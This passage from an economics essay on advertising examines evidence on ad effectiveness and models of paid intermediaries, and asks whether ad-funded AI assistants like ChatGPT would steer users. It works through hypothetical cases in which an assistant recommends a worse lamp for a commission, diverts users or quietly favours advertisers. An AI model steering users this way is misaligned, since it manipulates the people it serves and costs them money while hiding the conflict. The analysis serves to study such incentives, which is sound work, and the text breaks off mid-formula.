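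Showing fewer examples of possible loans had a similar effect, although it gave borrowers less information. The informative view doesn't easily explain either result. Borrowers who respond as strongly to a photo as to a large change in price are probably not comparing loans very carefully. They may still have benefited from borrowing, since a photo can prompt someone to accept a good offer. The researchers also found it hard to predict which features would work, so the lender couldn't easily have chosen the most persuasive letter in advance.

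Researchers have also looked at what people buy when they know the product well. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), by Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues, uses household shopping records to compare pharmacists with everyone else. The average shopper chose a national brand of headache remedy over a store brand 26% of the time, but pharmacists only 9% of the time. If the national brands offered something the store versions lacked, pharmacists should have been at least as willing as other shoppers to pay for it.

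In the same comparison for food, chefs bought fewer national brands of staples such as salt and sugar than similar people in other jobs. But Bronnenberg and colleagues concluded that misinformation explained very little of the extra price people paid for most food and drink brands, compared with a sizable share for health products. These findings show that many shoppers pay for a difference that experts don't think exists. They don't prove that ads created the mistaken beliefs, because packaging, habit and family advice also build trust in a brand.

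The ads themselves do little to correct the mistake. *Information Content of Advertising* (Anderson, Ciliberto and Liaukonyte, 2012) counted the factual claims, such as "fast" or "gentle on the stomach", in 4,503 American television commercials for painkillers from 2001 to 2005. The average ranged from 2.4 claims per commercial for Excedrin to almost 3.8 for Aleve. These brands spent between 18% and 29% of their sales revenue on advertising, so a large part of what customers paid went to advertising.

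Drugs that performed better on pain relief, speed or safety tended to have more informative ads, as the informative view would suggest. Comparative ads, which name a rival, also tended to be more informative. The largest brands gave less information, perhaps because viewers already knew what their products did. Brands also gave less when the generic version of their drug sold well. The generic has the same active ingredient, so an ad explaining how well that ingredient works also helps to sell the cheaper pill.

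This limits how informative advertising can be, even when every claim is true. The most useful fact for many buyers is that the store brand contains the same drug, and national brands have no reason to advertise that. An assistant can mention it in a sentence. Counting claims is a crude measure, though. "Fast" counts as one claim whether or not the viewer already knew the drug was fast, and Anderson and colleagues treated everything in a commercial that wasn't a factual claim as persuasion.

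### How much do ads change what people buy?

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Tom Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, describes experiments they ran at eBay. The company had been buying ads that appeared when people typed "eBay" into a search engine. When it stopped, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free link in the ordinary results, so eBay had been paying for visits that nearly all would have happened anyway.

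The company also switched off its ads for more general searches, such as for a particular guitar, in some parts of the United States. New and infrequent customers bought less without the ads. Regular customers hardly changed what they bought, yet they accounted for most of the clicks eBay paid for, so the ads lost money on average. Without an experiment, the ads had looked far more effective, because people who click on an ad for a guitar are often already about to buy one.

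The same problem affects the purchase data that advertisers send to OpenAI, which can't show what buyers would have done without the ad. A system that looks for likely buyers may therefore find people who would have bought anyway. That wastes the advertiser's money but does little harm to the user.

Television ads also have small effects. Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman studied 288 brands in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021). They estimated each brand's advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%. For the 157 brands with the most informative data, the median was 0.0085. At that elasticity, a brand that sells $100 million a year and spends $5 million on television ads would gain about $85,000 in sales by spending another $500,000, a 10% increase. The researchers found that more than 80% of brands were losing money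 on their last dollar of advertising.

Yoplait 150's elasticity was about 0.15, according to Adamopoulos. At that elasticity, the same $500,000 would bring in $1.5 million. The two estimates come from different methods and different decades, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. But the pattern matches eBay's, in that ads have the most effect on people who don't yet know the product and very little on people who do.

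These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that advertisers can create whatever desires they like. If 10% more advertising changes sales by less than a tenth of a percent, the extra commercials do little to change the average viewer's tastes. Small effects also limit the benefits of advertising, because an ad that doesn't change what people buy hasn't helped them find a better product.

The weak effects found for the ad formats that researchers have studied are only partly reassuring, for three reasons. First, the television study measured the effect of somewhat more advertising for brands that most viewers already knew, so we can learn little from it about what decades of earlier ads did. Second, the average effect can be small even if an ad strongly affects a few people. If a loan ad leads one viewer in a thousand to borrow money that he can't repay, it severely harms him while barely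 changing sales. Third, an advertiser that loses money on television has a strong reason to pay more for ads that work better.

### What happens to users who never see ads?

Effects on sales don't show whether people are better off with ads. In the largest experiment on that question, Facebook has kept ads out of the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users since 2013. In 2022, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered money to users from both groups, with and without ads, to give up Facebook for a month (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025). Each person could accept or refuse one offer of between $5 and $100, knowing that only a random few of those who accepted would be paid.

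The researchers used 53,083 answers to estimate the offer that half of each group would refuse. It was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the margin of error, ads could lower Facebook's value to the median user by as much as about $3 a month or raise it by as much as about $1.25.

That result is precise compared with what Facebook was worth to these users, since $3 is only about a tenth of that value. It is less precise compared with what Facebook earns from ads. Its revenue in early 2022 was $16.10 a month per user in the United States and Canada and $5.12 in Europe. A $3 loss would equal about a fifth of the US and Canadian figure and more than half of the European one.

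Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, and another had worked there during the research. The sample was also a small fraction of the 9.6 million people Facebook invited. Users with ads had on average been on Facebook slightly longer than those without, which suggests that the people who hated the ads most had not already left. The researchers also got the same result when they analyzed newer and older accounts separately.

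The more serious limitation is that the experiment measures only how much people think Facebook is worth to them. Annoying ads should lower that amount, and useful ones should raise it. But someone who bought a disappointing mug because of an ad may blame the mug rather than Facebook, or may never realise that there was a better one. The result is therefore good evidence that most people don't mind Facebook's ads very much, but weak evidence on whether the ads lead them to buy the right things.

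Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that people who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. They couldn't tell whether the ads sent people to other websites or took the place of more interesting posts. Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang found the opposite effect in *Are consumers averse to sponsored messages?* (2024). When a search engine made ads less prominent for some users, those people used it less than people who saw the more prominent ads. The more prominent ads also sent more traffic to newer websites, which the ordinary results often missed. People who are searching for something may welcome an ad that offers it, whereas an ad among friends' posts is more of an interruption. Ads in an assistant could be received either way, depending on whether the user is shopping.

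Both experiments removed or reduced ads for some people but left the rest of the market unchanged. A Facebook user without ads still buys from companies that compete by advertising to everyone else, and so may get lower prices partly because of ads they never see. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point to evidence that when digital ads in the United States became less effective, markets became more concentrated and prices rose, which would repeat the eyeglass result on a larger scale.

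### Are the advertised products any good?

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, compared advertised products with competing products they found by searching online. They asked 487 Americans to visit ordinary websites on their own computers and send in links to the ads they saw, which gave the researchers 1,169 usable products. The competing products were about 10% cheaper on average.

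That comparison could be unfair if the advertised products were better, but 609 of them were also on sale elsewhere in exactly the same form. For these, the price in the ad was almost 8% below the average on the first page of search results, so clicking on the ad was better on average than picking a result at random. It was still almost 8% above the lowest price on that page, which shoppers could have found by comparing.

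The sellers in the ads were somewhat worse than those in search results. More of them had an F from the Better Business Bureau, which grades companies partly on how they deal with complaints, and their average customer rating was 3.41 stars, compared with 3.53. The ads were also more likely to come from small and unfamiliar sellers. The 20 most common websites accounted for half of the search results but only 35% of the ads. On the informative view, introducing buyers to unfamiliar sellers is a benefit of advertising, but some of those sellers are unfamiliar because they are worse.

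A second study of about the same size found a larger price gap. Jiang reports in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* that products in ads cost 25% more on average than those in search results, compared with 8.5% in a later analysis of the first study. Both studies found higher prices in ads, but the estimates differ so much between similar studies that neither is reliable for online ads in general.

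The second study also cast doubt on how much the targeting helped. People found the targeted products more relevant than random ones, but an updated version of the paper (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) traced this to people who had already searched for the product. An ad for shoes is relevant to someone who looked at shoes yesterday, but it may not save her much effort. The researchers also estimated consumer surplus from how likely people said they were to buy each product. Surplus was lowest for random products, and it was slightly higher for search results than for targeted ads once the researchers accounted for the quality of the sellers.

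So targeted ads seem better than random ones and a little worse than searching for products oneself. In slides for a 2024 conference, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cautioned that their results cover display ads on desktop computers and might not apply to phones, social media or shops such as Amazon. The comparison also leaves out the time spent searching, and some people wouldn't have searched at all.

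Studies of ad blockers give a rough idea of what people do without ads. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Vilma Todri, who found that people spent less after installing an ad blocker, especially on brands that were new to them. We can't tell from Todri's data whether spending less left people better off. In a 2020 lab experiment, Alisa Frik and colleagues found that blocking search ads mostly made no difference to how well people did as shoppers.

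### Applying this to assistants

eBay's ads achieved so little partly because the free link was just below them. ChatGPT's current format resembles this, since the organic answer sits above the ad and can mention the same product or a better one. If an advertiser could pay to shape the answer itself, the user would have no unpaid version to fall back on. The eBay result then gives no reason to expect a small effect.

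The small average effects of television ads may not apply to assistants either. Most viewers of a Tylenol commercial decided what they thought of Tylenol long ago. People often ask an assistant about things they don't know, such as which heat pump to install or whether they need a particular kind of insurance. They are more like the people whom ads did influence, such as eBay's infrequent customers and the households that had never tried Yoplait 150. Whether the advice is good or bad also matters most to them.

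An assistant can also adapt to the person it is talking to. The South African lender had to print its letters in advance and didn't know which features would work. An assistant trained on which replies led to sales could learn which ones work, and for which users. Research on fixed ads can't show how much more persuasive this would be.

The benefits of advertising may also differ with assistants. Eyeglass ads lowered prices in 1963 because finding a cheap shop was hard, and an assistant that can compare fifty shops in seconds already solves much of that problem. Ads would still help with products the assistant misses, which is likely to happen most often with new and small sellers. But the advertised product has to beat the best option the assistant could find without the ad. In the studies of targeted ads, it usually didn't beat the cheapest option on the first page of search results.

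The Facebook result is the hardest to apply to AI assistants. Facebook's ads appear between posts from friends and other accounts, and no advertiser needs to change those posts to make a sale. With an assistant, the main concern is that answers get worse without the user noticing, and asking people what the service is worth to them wouldn't detect that. Even for annoyance, the Facebook experiment could reliably detect only a drop of $3.18 a month or more in what the service was worth to users. That is about $38 a year, roughly fifteen times what ChatGPT's ads bring in per weekly user. OpenAI could withhold ads from a random group of free users, as Facebook did, but it would need to track what both groups bought and how well those purchases suited them.

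## When does a paid adviser steer its users?

On the informative view, ads are valuable because they tell buyers things they don't know. A good assistant with access to products, prices and reviews can tell users much of this before any ad appears, which leaves advertisers little to add. Companies would still pay for a more prominent place or a warmer recommendation. So as assistants improve, a larger share of their owners' advertising income would have to come from influencing users rather than informing them. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect ads to push assistants toward persuasion.

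Brin and Page (1998) made a version of this argument in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, while they were building Google, which did not yet sell ads. They noted that a major search engine didn't return a large airline's homepage to people who searched for its name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search. A better search engine would have made the ad unnecessary and might have lost the airline's ad revenue. More generally, they argued that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

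In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected ad-funded search engines to favour advertisers over users. In their prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they thought an engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. But they conceded that two kinds of advertiser would always pay. Some want people to switch products and are mostly buying influence, while others have something "genuinely new" and so have information to offer.

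### What sellers know that an assistant doesn't

Businesses often know things that an assistant can miss, even if it searches the web before it answers. A hotel knows that it has twelve empty rooms tonight, and a shop knows that it cut its prices an hour ago. A company that launched a product yesterday may be the only one that knows much about it.

That gives sellers a good reason to send information to assistants, but not obviously a reason to pay. The hotel would gladly list its empty rooms in a free data feed, and the assistant could mention them in an organic answer whenever they suited the user.

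Payment might still help an assistant sort offers. If submitting an offer is free, the assistant may receive millions, many of them worthless, and a fee discourages sellers who don't expect anyone to buy. A high bid can also reveal something the assistant couldn't have found out, such as that a plumber has a free afternoon and is eager for work. But a bid reflects how much the seller gains from a sale, which may have little to do with how much the user gains.

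Better assistants could also make ads more useful. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, point out that a more capable AI model better understands what a user needs, which helps its owner match ads to users. They therefore assume that advertising income rises with the quality of the service. They don't test this assumption, but it is plausible. If it is right, the remaining ads could be better matched to users than today's, even though fewer users need them.

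The redundancy argument works well for established products with public prices, such as a famous painkiller, because their makers have little new to announce. It works less well for new products, such as Yoplait 150 when it launched. Even for famous products, the argument shows only what advertisers would like to buy. Whether an assistant's owner would sell it depends on what the owner would lose by steering users.

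### When steering pays

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a desk lamp. Lamp A would give her $40 of consumer surplus, and its maker pays the assistant's owner nothing. Lamp B would give her $20, and its maker pays a $10 commission. Recommending B costs the user $20 and earns the owner $10, as long as she doesn't find out and leave. Steering therefore pays if

commission > chance that the user leaves × future profit from that user

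If 10% of users notice that B was a poor recommendation and a fifth of those leave, the chance of losing her is 2%. Since $10 divided by 0.02 is $500, steering pays unless the owner expects to make at least $500 from her in the future.

Few users of a consumer assistant are worth that much. A subscriber to ChatGPT's Go plan would have to stay for more than five years to pay $500, before OpenAI's costs. ChatGPT's ads bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, so even if that grew tenfold and a free user stayed for ten years, she would bring in only $250. These figures are evidence of an incentive to steer users, not evidence that ChatGPT does so, and OpenAI says that advertisers can't influence its answers. The figures also leave out the revenue OpenAI would lose from other users who might leave if a journalist exposed the steering, which could easily be the larger loss.

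The break-even point moves a lot when the details change.

| Version of the example | Extra income from steering | Steering pays if her future profit is below |
|---|---|---|
| B pays $10 per sale | $10 | $500 |
| B pays $6 per click | $6 | $300 |
| B pays six cents per view | $0 | Never pays |
| B pays $10 per sale and A pays $8 | $2 | $100 |
| B pays $10 per sale and A pays $12 | −$2 | Never pays |
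| B pays $10 per sale, but only 1% of users notice | $10 | $5,000 |

If B's maker pays per view, its ad can appear below the answer whichever lamp the assistant recommends, so the owner earns six cents either way. If the maker pays per click, the owner can profit from a description that makes the user curious enough to click, even if she is disappointed a minute later. If the maker pays per sale, the owner earns nothing from clicks that don't lead to a purchase, but it has a financial interest in which lamp she buys.

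### When the better product can outbid the worse one

In the table, steering users toward B no longer pays once A's maker offers more than B's. Commissions sometimes favor the best product in this way, because its maker earns the most from each recommendation and so outbids the others. Whether that happens depends on why A is better for the user.

Suppose first that A and B are the same lamp, which is worth $100 to the user and costs $50 to make. If A's maker charges $60, she gains $40 and the maker earns $10. If B's maker charges $80, she gains $20 and the maker earns $30. B's maker can outbid A's for the assistant's recommendation because it charges her $20 more. A's maker can compete only by raising its price, and if it also charges $80, she gains $20 whichever lamp the assistant recommends.

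If A were a better design, worth $130 to her, and cost $50 to make, she and the maker would each gain $40 at a price of $90. A's maker could then outbid B's, and the commission would lead the assistant to recommend the right lamp. Bidding works when the same advantage, such as a better design or a cheaper factory, benefits both the user and the seller, but it fails when the seller's margin is high because the user pays too much.

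Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, modelled this bidding with financial and medical advice in mind. Two sellers offer commissions to an adviser, who knows more than the customer about which product would suit her. The adviser thinks that A is the more suitable product with probability q. Selling her the less suitable one costs the adviser an amount w, which could stand for a fine, lost future business or a guilty conscience. If the commissions are f_A and f_B, the adviser recommends A when

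q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to be suitable. But if w is $40 and A's maker pays $20 more than B's, the adviser recommends A whenever it has at least a 25% chance of being the suitable one.

In the lamp example, the owner is certain that A is better, and w is 2% of the user's future profit. Under the formula, a smaller difference in commission is enough to steer an adviser who is less certain. If w is $10, an adviser who is sure about A will recommend B only if its commission is at least $10 higher, while for one who is 60% sure, $2 is enough. Commissions should therefore have the most effect on close calls. Each user loses less in a close call but will also find it harder to tell that anything went wrong, and an assistant may make many of them.

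Inderst and Ottaviani show that commissions needn't distort advice. If both sellers have the same costs, they offer the same commission, so the adviser has no financial reason to favor either and recommends the more suitable product. This holds even if the adviser hardly cares about the customer, although the commissions are then higher. If one seller has lower costs, it earns more on each sale, so it offers a higher commission and gets more of the recommendations. Up to a point this is efficient, because when two products suit someone about equally well, society is better off with the one that costs less to make. The low-cost seller gets too few recommendations if the adviser cares a lot about suitability, and too many if the adviser cares little.

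Users don't share in these gains, however. Each seller in the model charges exactly what its product is worth on average to a customer who is advised to buy it, so customers break even and the sellers and the adviser keep any gain in efficiency.

Customers break even only because they understand the adviser's incentives. Suppose the right product is worth $100 and the wrong one $20, and the adviser's estimate of q, the chance that A is suitable, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A neutral adviser's recommendation of A is right 75% of the time, so A is worth $80 on average when recommended. If the adviser instead recommends A whenever its estimate is at least 25%, the recommendation is right only 62.5% of the time and A is worth $70. A customer who believes the advice is neutral will pay $80 and lose $10 on average.

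The model also leaves out options that have no seller. Its adviser always prefers a sale to no sale, and chooses between two companies that can both pay. But the best answer about the lamp may be to move the desk closer to the window. In Anthropic's example of the user who can't sleep, it may be to drink less coffee. Competition between advertisers won't produce a bid for either of these, so commissions tilt advice toward buying something even when they don't favor one seller over another. This seems the most serious gap in the case for letting sellers bid.

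### Sending people the long way round

An intermediary can profit from steering users without fooling them. In the model in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007), a profitable intermediary may deliberately make its recommendations worse even though users know exactly how good they are. The intermediary controls access to two shops and earns money from every visit. Each user would like one shop more than the other but doesn't know which, and each visit takes some effort. The intermediary knows which shop each user would prefer, and it chooses how often to send users there first.

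Suppose 100 people each value a visit to one shop at $8 and a visit to the other at $2. Each would pay some amount between $0 and $10 to avoid the effort of a visit, and these amounts are spread evenly across the group. The intermediary earns $1 when someone visits their preferred shop and $3 when they visit the other. If it always sends people to their preferred shop first, 80 people use the service. The 20 who mind the effort least then visit the other shop too, so the intermediary earns $140. If it picks the first shop at random, only 60 people use the service. The same 20 still visit both shops, but half of the remaining 40 now visit the other shop before their preferred one, so the intermediary earns $180.

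The general condition for making recommendations at least slightly worse is

r_L · [F(h) − F(l)] > r_H · (h − l) · f(h)

where h and l are the values of the preferred shop and the other one, and r_H and r_L are what the intermediary earns on average from a visit to each. F is the share of people whose effort cost is below a given amount, and f(h) measures how many people are on the verge of staying away. The left side is the income from extra visits, and the right side is the income lost when people leave. With effort costs spread evenly, the condition becomes r_L > r_H, so the intermediary diverts people whenever the shop they like less pays more.

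Hagiu and Jullien think this explains why articles in fashion magazines are so hard to find. Most readers want the articles, but nearly all the money comes from the ads. A free assistant has a similar imbalance, because it earns money directly from ads but not from organic answers. Users are less likely to be steered when many of them are close to leaving, as they may be if they can easily switch to a rival assistant, though the 2007 model has only one intermediary.

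It also makes no difference in the basic model whether shops pay per click or give up a share of their sales, because every visit brings in money. But in Hagiu and Jullien's *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation, and Platform Competition*, platforms that charge users for access have a weaker incentive to divert them, presumably because they lose a fee for each user who leaves.

The model assumes that the intermediary can make a credible public promise about the quality of its recommendations. Without one, it would gain by making them slightly worse than users expected, whatever quality they expected, so sensible users would trust it no more than a coin toss. An owner therefore benefits if users can believe a promise like answer independence, but it would also profit from breaking that promise if nobody could check.

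### When the free answer competes with the ad

A search engine's unpaid results attract users, but they can also take business from the ads next to them. White (2013), in *Search Engines*, studied this trade-off with one search engine and a group of identical sellers. Users learn what a product is worth to them only after they search for it. A seller pays more to appear on the page if it faces fewer competitors there, so the search engine is partly selling the power to charge high prices. The limit is that people who expect high prices won't bother to search. If only advertisers appear on the page, the search engine's best price p for a product that costs c satisfies

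(p − c)/p = 1/(ε_m + ε_D)

where ε_D measures how strongly a higher price discourages people from buying and ε_m how strongly it discourages them from searching in the first place. An ordinary monopolist would consider only ε_D and charge more. Users still pay more than it costs to supply the product.

White then let sellers who don't pay appear in the unpaid results. In his example, people value a product at between nothing and $1, and supplying it costs nothing. If users hardly care about the unpaid results, the search engine shows almost none and lets in about three advertisers, and the price is 25 cents. If users care about them moderately, the search engine does best by showing seven sellers, a third of whom pay nothing, and the price falls to 12.5 cents.

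Users gain if better unpaid results bring in sellers who compete with the advertisers. They may gain much less, or even lose, if the improvement only makes searching quicker, because the search engine then typically lets advertisers charge more. Either way, the search engine provides worse results than it could. White (2008), in an earlier version of *Search Engines*, found that it has an incentive to hold back quality even when improving it would cost nothing.

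An assistant faces the same trade-off more sharply. A page of search results might list the cheaper lamp in the middle, where many people would miss it. An assistant can say in the first sentence of its organic answer that the cheaper lamp is just as good, directly above an ad for the expensive one. That serves the user well and helps the assistant's reputation, but it makes the ad nearly worthless.

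### Bias without a payment from anyone

Banning sellers from paying for recommendations wouldn't remove every incentive to steer users. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) models a search engine that sends each user to one of two websites and takes no money from either. All three earn their revenue from advertising, users dislike ads, and only the search engine knows which website would suit a particular user. Advertisers can reach a user on the search engine or on the website she visits afterwards, so ad space on the search engine is worth less if she goes to a website with many ads. The search engine therefore sends too many users to the website that competes with it less for advertisers.

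This bias disappears if the two websites are alike, or if advertisers don't treat the two kinds of ad as substitutes. Giving the search engine a share of one website's revenue gives it a reason to favour that website, but also makes every user worth more to it, so it has more to lose from bad results. If it already favoured the website, the revenue share reduces bias when sending 1% more people there would drive away more than 1% of users, and increases bias when it would drive away less than 1%.

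ChatGPT is in a roughly similar position when a user asks about lamps and the most useful reply would be a link to a review site full of ads. OpenAI and the review site sell ads to some of the same companies, so OpenAI has a reason to keep the user in the conversation even if no lamp maker has paid it.

Bias can also change what sellers offer. *A model of biased intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) finds that the effect on users depends on whether their interests align with the favoured seller's. Suppose a free app earns money from each user, and a recommendation will bring it a million more. The app's maker then has a good reason to pay for a new feature, because the feature costs the same however many people use it. The app improves, and users can end up better off than with unbiased advice. A hotel that can count on recommendations has a good reason to raise its rates, which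 leaves its guests worse off. De Cornière and Taylor call the first case congruence and the second conflict. Most shopping questions people ask an assistant are probably closer to the hotel case, because the seller sets a price and raising it directly hurts the buyer.

They also cite a Forbes report that 85% of Amazon customers choose the Amazon product that the company's voice assistant recommends. Some of those customers would have picked it anyway. But a person who hears one suggestion has less to compare it with than a person looking at a page of results, so a favoured position in a conversation is worth more to sellers.

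### When users never find out

The lamp example assumed that 10% of users notice a bad recommendation, but for some products almost nobody does. A buyer of vitamin pills may never learn whether they did anything, and a saver who retires with $300,000 can't see that a better fund would have left them with $340,000. Economists use the term "credence qualities" for qualities that buyers have to take on trust even after using the product. As the share of users who notice approaches zero, the break-even future profit grows without limit, and the risk of losing customers stops being a reason to give good advice. The w in Inderst and Ottaviani's formula then has to come entirely from other sources, such as fines or professional standards.

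Brin and Page expected a version of this in search. The search engine OpenText reportedly sold places at the top of its results, which caused an uproar, and it did not survive as a search engine. Brin and Page worried more about a search engine that quietly raised the scores of friendly companies a little and lowered those of their competitors. Because even experts find it very hard to evaluate search engines, this could go on for years and have a large effect on the market.

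People can also be steered towards products that they can judge after using them. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) identifies conditions under which a monopolist selling such a product, known as an experience good, profits from personalised recommendations that reduce welfare.

Financial and medical advice are the closest existing markets to ad-funded AI assistants, because clients often can't judge the advice and sellers have long paid the advisers. Inderst and Ottaviani report allegations that makers of artificial hips and knees gave physician consultants more than $800 million between 2002 and 2006. They also quote a 1948 complaint by the American Medical Association that eye doctors were sending patients to opticians who gave the doctors part of the fee, rather than to those who did the best work.

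Investors seem to do worse when their advisers earn more in commission. BETTER FINANCE's *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022) cites a study in which every 1% paid in commissions was associated with a 1.4% loss in gross returns. Gross returns are measured before fees, so the investments themselves must have performed worse. Other studies found a much smaller effect, a 0.5% fall in net returns for every 1% of commission. BETTER FINANCE represents investors and opposes these payments, so it may not have chosen the studies neutrally. The correlations also don't prove that commissions led advisers to change their recommendations, because less experienced investors may both choose worse funds and use advisers who work on commission.

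A change in the rules gives better evidence, because researchers can compare the same market before and after. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied a retirement market in which customers pay the commissions themselves and can see how large they are. Two successive reforms narrowed the gap in what advisers earned on different products. Some of the changes in what customers bought were consistent with advisers having steered them toward products that paid advisers more, while others were harder to explain. Steering may therefore persist even when customers know about the commission.

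Alcalde and Vial also argue that policies to reduce advisers' bias can affect the market in ways that aren't obvious, even when commissions are this transparent. Such policies might, for example, raise prices. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, less biased advice lets the favoured seller charge more, because its product is then worth more on average to the people told to buy it. With the numbers used earlier, A's price would rise from $70 to $80. Users of an honest assistant could also face higher prices unless it told them where to buy the product for less.

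## Is competition for attention zero-sum?

In advertising, sellers compete for buyers, and platforms compete for the time people spend where the ads are. A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, another loses. Some competition between sellers is close to zero-sum, but the money they spend on ads goes to the platform and can pay for a free assistant. Competition between platforms can leave everyone worse off, including the platforms.

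### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Combative advertising only moves buyers between rivals. For example, two sellers might split 100 buyers evenly and earn $10 per buyer. If only one spends $200 on ads, it wins over 30 of the other's buyers. If both do, the campaigns cancel out.

| Who advertises | Seller A keeps | Seller B keeps | The platform collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 | $500 | $0 |
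| Only A | $600 | $200 | $200 |
| Both | $300 | $300 | $400 |

A gets more by advertising whether B advertises ($300 instead of $200) or not ($600 instead of $500). The same is true for B, so both advertise and each gets $300, though each would get $500 if neither advertised.

Every row adds up to $1,000. If showing the ads costs nothing, the platform gains what the sellers lose, and buyers may benefit if the $400 funds something they use. The waste is the work that goes into the ads and the time people spend looking at them.

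The platform could also charge more. A seller whose rival advertises loses $300 by not advertising, so it would pay almost $300 for a campaign that only keeps its existing customers. This may explain why famous brands buy ads on searches for their own names, even though such ads did almost nothing for eBay. Prat and Valletti (2022), in *Attention Oligopoly*, suggest that the brands are defending themselves. They cite a 2018 study by Simonov and colleagues, in which such ads increased a brand's clicks by only 1–4%, but a brand could lose 18–42% of its clicks if a competitor took the space.

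Painkiller makers seem to have been in a similar position. Their television commercials often attacked a named rival, and the attacks hurt the rival more than they helped the advertiser. Anderson, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015) simulated a ban on these comparative ads and found that the industry's profits would rise. But comparative ads were also relatively informative, so ending them could have left buyers knowing less.

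### When buyers or sellers gain

The example changes if the ads bring in people who would otherwise have bought nothing. With both sellers advertising, 40 new buyers would cover the whole $400, and any more would leave the sellers better off than without ads.

Ads can also match buyers with products that suit them better without changing either seller's total. Suppose sellers A and B have 50 buyers each, and ads lead 20 people to move from A to B and another 20 to move from B to A. Each seller still has 50 buyers, but if all 40 people now have a product worth $5 more to them, buyers have gained $200. Someone looking only at sales figures would miss this gain and conclude that both campaigns had achieved nothing.

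Even ads that only pull people back and forth can affect prices. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2009), in *A Theory of Combative Advertising*, placed buyers along a line between two sellers, according to whose product they prefer, and let each seller's ads pull people toward its own end. When the sellers are alike and production costs nothing, the price works out as

p = t / f(½)

where t is again people's dislike of a poor fit, and f(½) is the density of buyers in the middle, which is 1 without ads. Those buyers could go either way, so sellers cut prices to win them. If the price is $10 without ads and advertising leaves a fifth fewer people in the middle, the price rises to $12.50. If the opposing pulls leave a tenth more people there, it falls to about $9.10.

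Persuasive ads can lower prices, although most economists who hold the persuasive view expect the opposite. Chen and colleagues also found that sellers can profit when advertising costs rise, because they then buy fewer of the ads that had been driving prices down. Whether ads raise or lower prices depends on how people respond to them, and a lab experiment by Chen and colleagues supported this account.

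### Too many messages, or too few openings

So far we have assumed that each ad reaches its audience, but people can notice only so much. Anderson and de Palma (2012), in *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age*, concluded that limited attention leads to too much advertising overall, although the mix across industries is right. As with overfishing, each seller considers its own chance of catching someone's attention but not the attention it takes from other sellers.

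Suppose a woman notices ten ads a day, however many she receives. Ten sellers send one ad each, and each earns $4 if she notices its ad. An unlimited number of sellers with less useful products could also send one ad each, but would earn only $1 if she noticed it. If an ad costs 5 cents to send, the less useful sellers keep joining until she receives 200 ads and notices one in twenty. Each of the first ten sellers then makes an average profit of 15 cents. If the cost rises to 20 cents, she receives only 50 ads and notices one in five, so their average profit rises to 60 cents. The less useful sellers break even in both cases. In a related model of "shouting to be heard", Anderson and de Palma found that raising the cost of messages can make every sender better off.

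An assistant's owner can prevent overcrowding by selling only one ad space under each reply, and it has a reason to, because advertisers pay less for space that people ignore. But an owner that controls advertisers' access to users can also restrict that access too much, which is Prat and Valletti's main concern. In their model, platforms know what each user wants to buy, and they sell targeted ads to either a familiar company or a newcomer.

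In a made-up example, a familiar fridge maker earns $10 from a customer who knows only its brand, but $5 if she also hears about a newcomer, which then earns $3. The familiar company would pay up to $5 to stop her hearing about the newcomer. If she uses one platform with one ad space, outbidding the newcomer costs only $3. If she uses two independent platforms, blocking the newcomer on both costs $6, which is more than it's worth, so she hears about the newcomer. If the platforms merge and sell both spaces together, the newcomer will pay only $3 for the pair, so blocking it is worthwhile again.

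The blocking harms buyers even though the ads are truthful and the platform is free. Prat and Valletti conclude that regulators should look at how many platforms each person uses, because total market shares may not reveal that some people depend on only one. They offer property websites as an imperfect example. Zillow and Trulia, the two largest in the United States, announced their merger in 2014. The combined company then began charging estate agents for prominent places in its results, where both sites had previously shown neutral lists.

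In *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) took a less favourable view of breaking up platforms. They used experiments that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram and tracked where their time went. Only 5.4% of the time people stopped spending on Facebook went to Instagram. If the two had separate owners, they would therefore compete more for advertisers than for users, and show more ads at lower prices. Katz and Allcott estimated that users would lose, advertisers would gain, and total surplus would change by at most about 1%.

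In both models, a break-up can lead to more ads, but the models use different measures of those ads' value. Katz and Allcott assume that people's feelings about ads already reflect what they gain from the products. In Prat and Valletti's model, the extra ads help new sellers enter the market, which lowers prices. Someone who pays less for a fridge because of this competition is unlikely to credit Instagram's ads, so Katz and Allcott's estimate probably misses some of the benefit.

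This matters for assistants because many people may come to rely on just one. An established brand could then buy the only ad space in the conversation to keep a newcomer out. This would do less harm if the organic answer mentioned the newcomer anyway.

### Competing for the same evening

Competition between platforms usually sounds like good news for users, since a platform has to be worth visiting. Ichihashi and Kim (2023), in *Addictive Platforms*, identified conditions under which it makes the services worse. Their platforms are free and earn money from the time people spend on them. Each one chooses how "addictive" to be, and the user's benefit is

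u(a, d)

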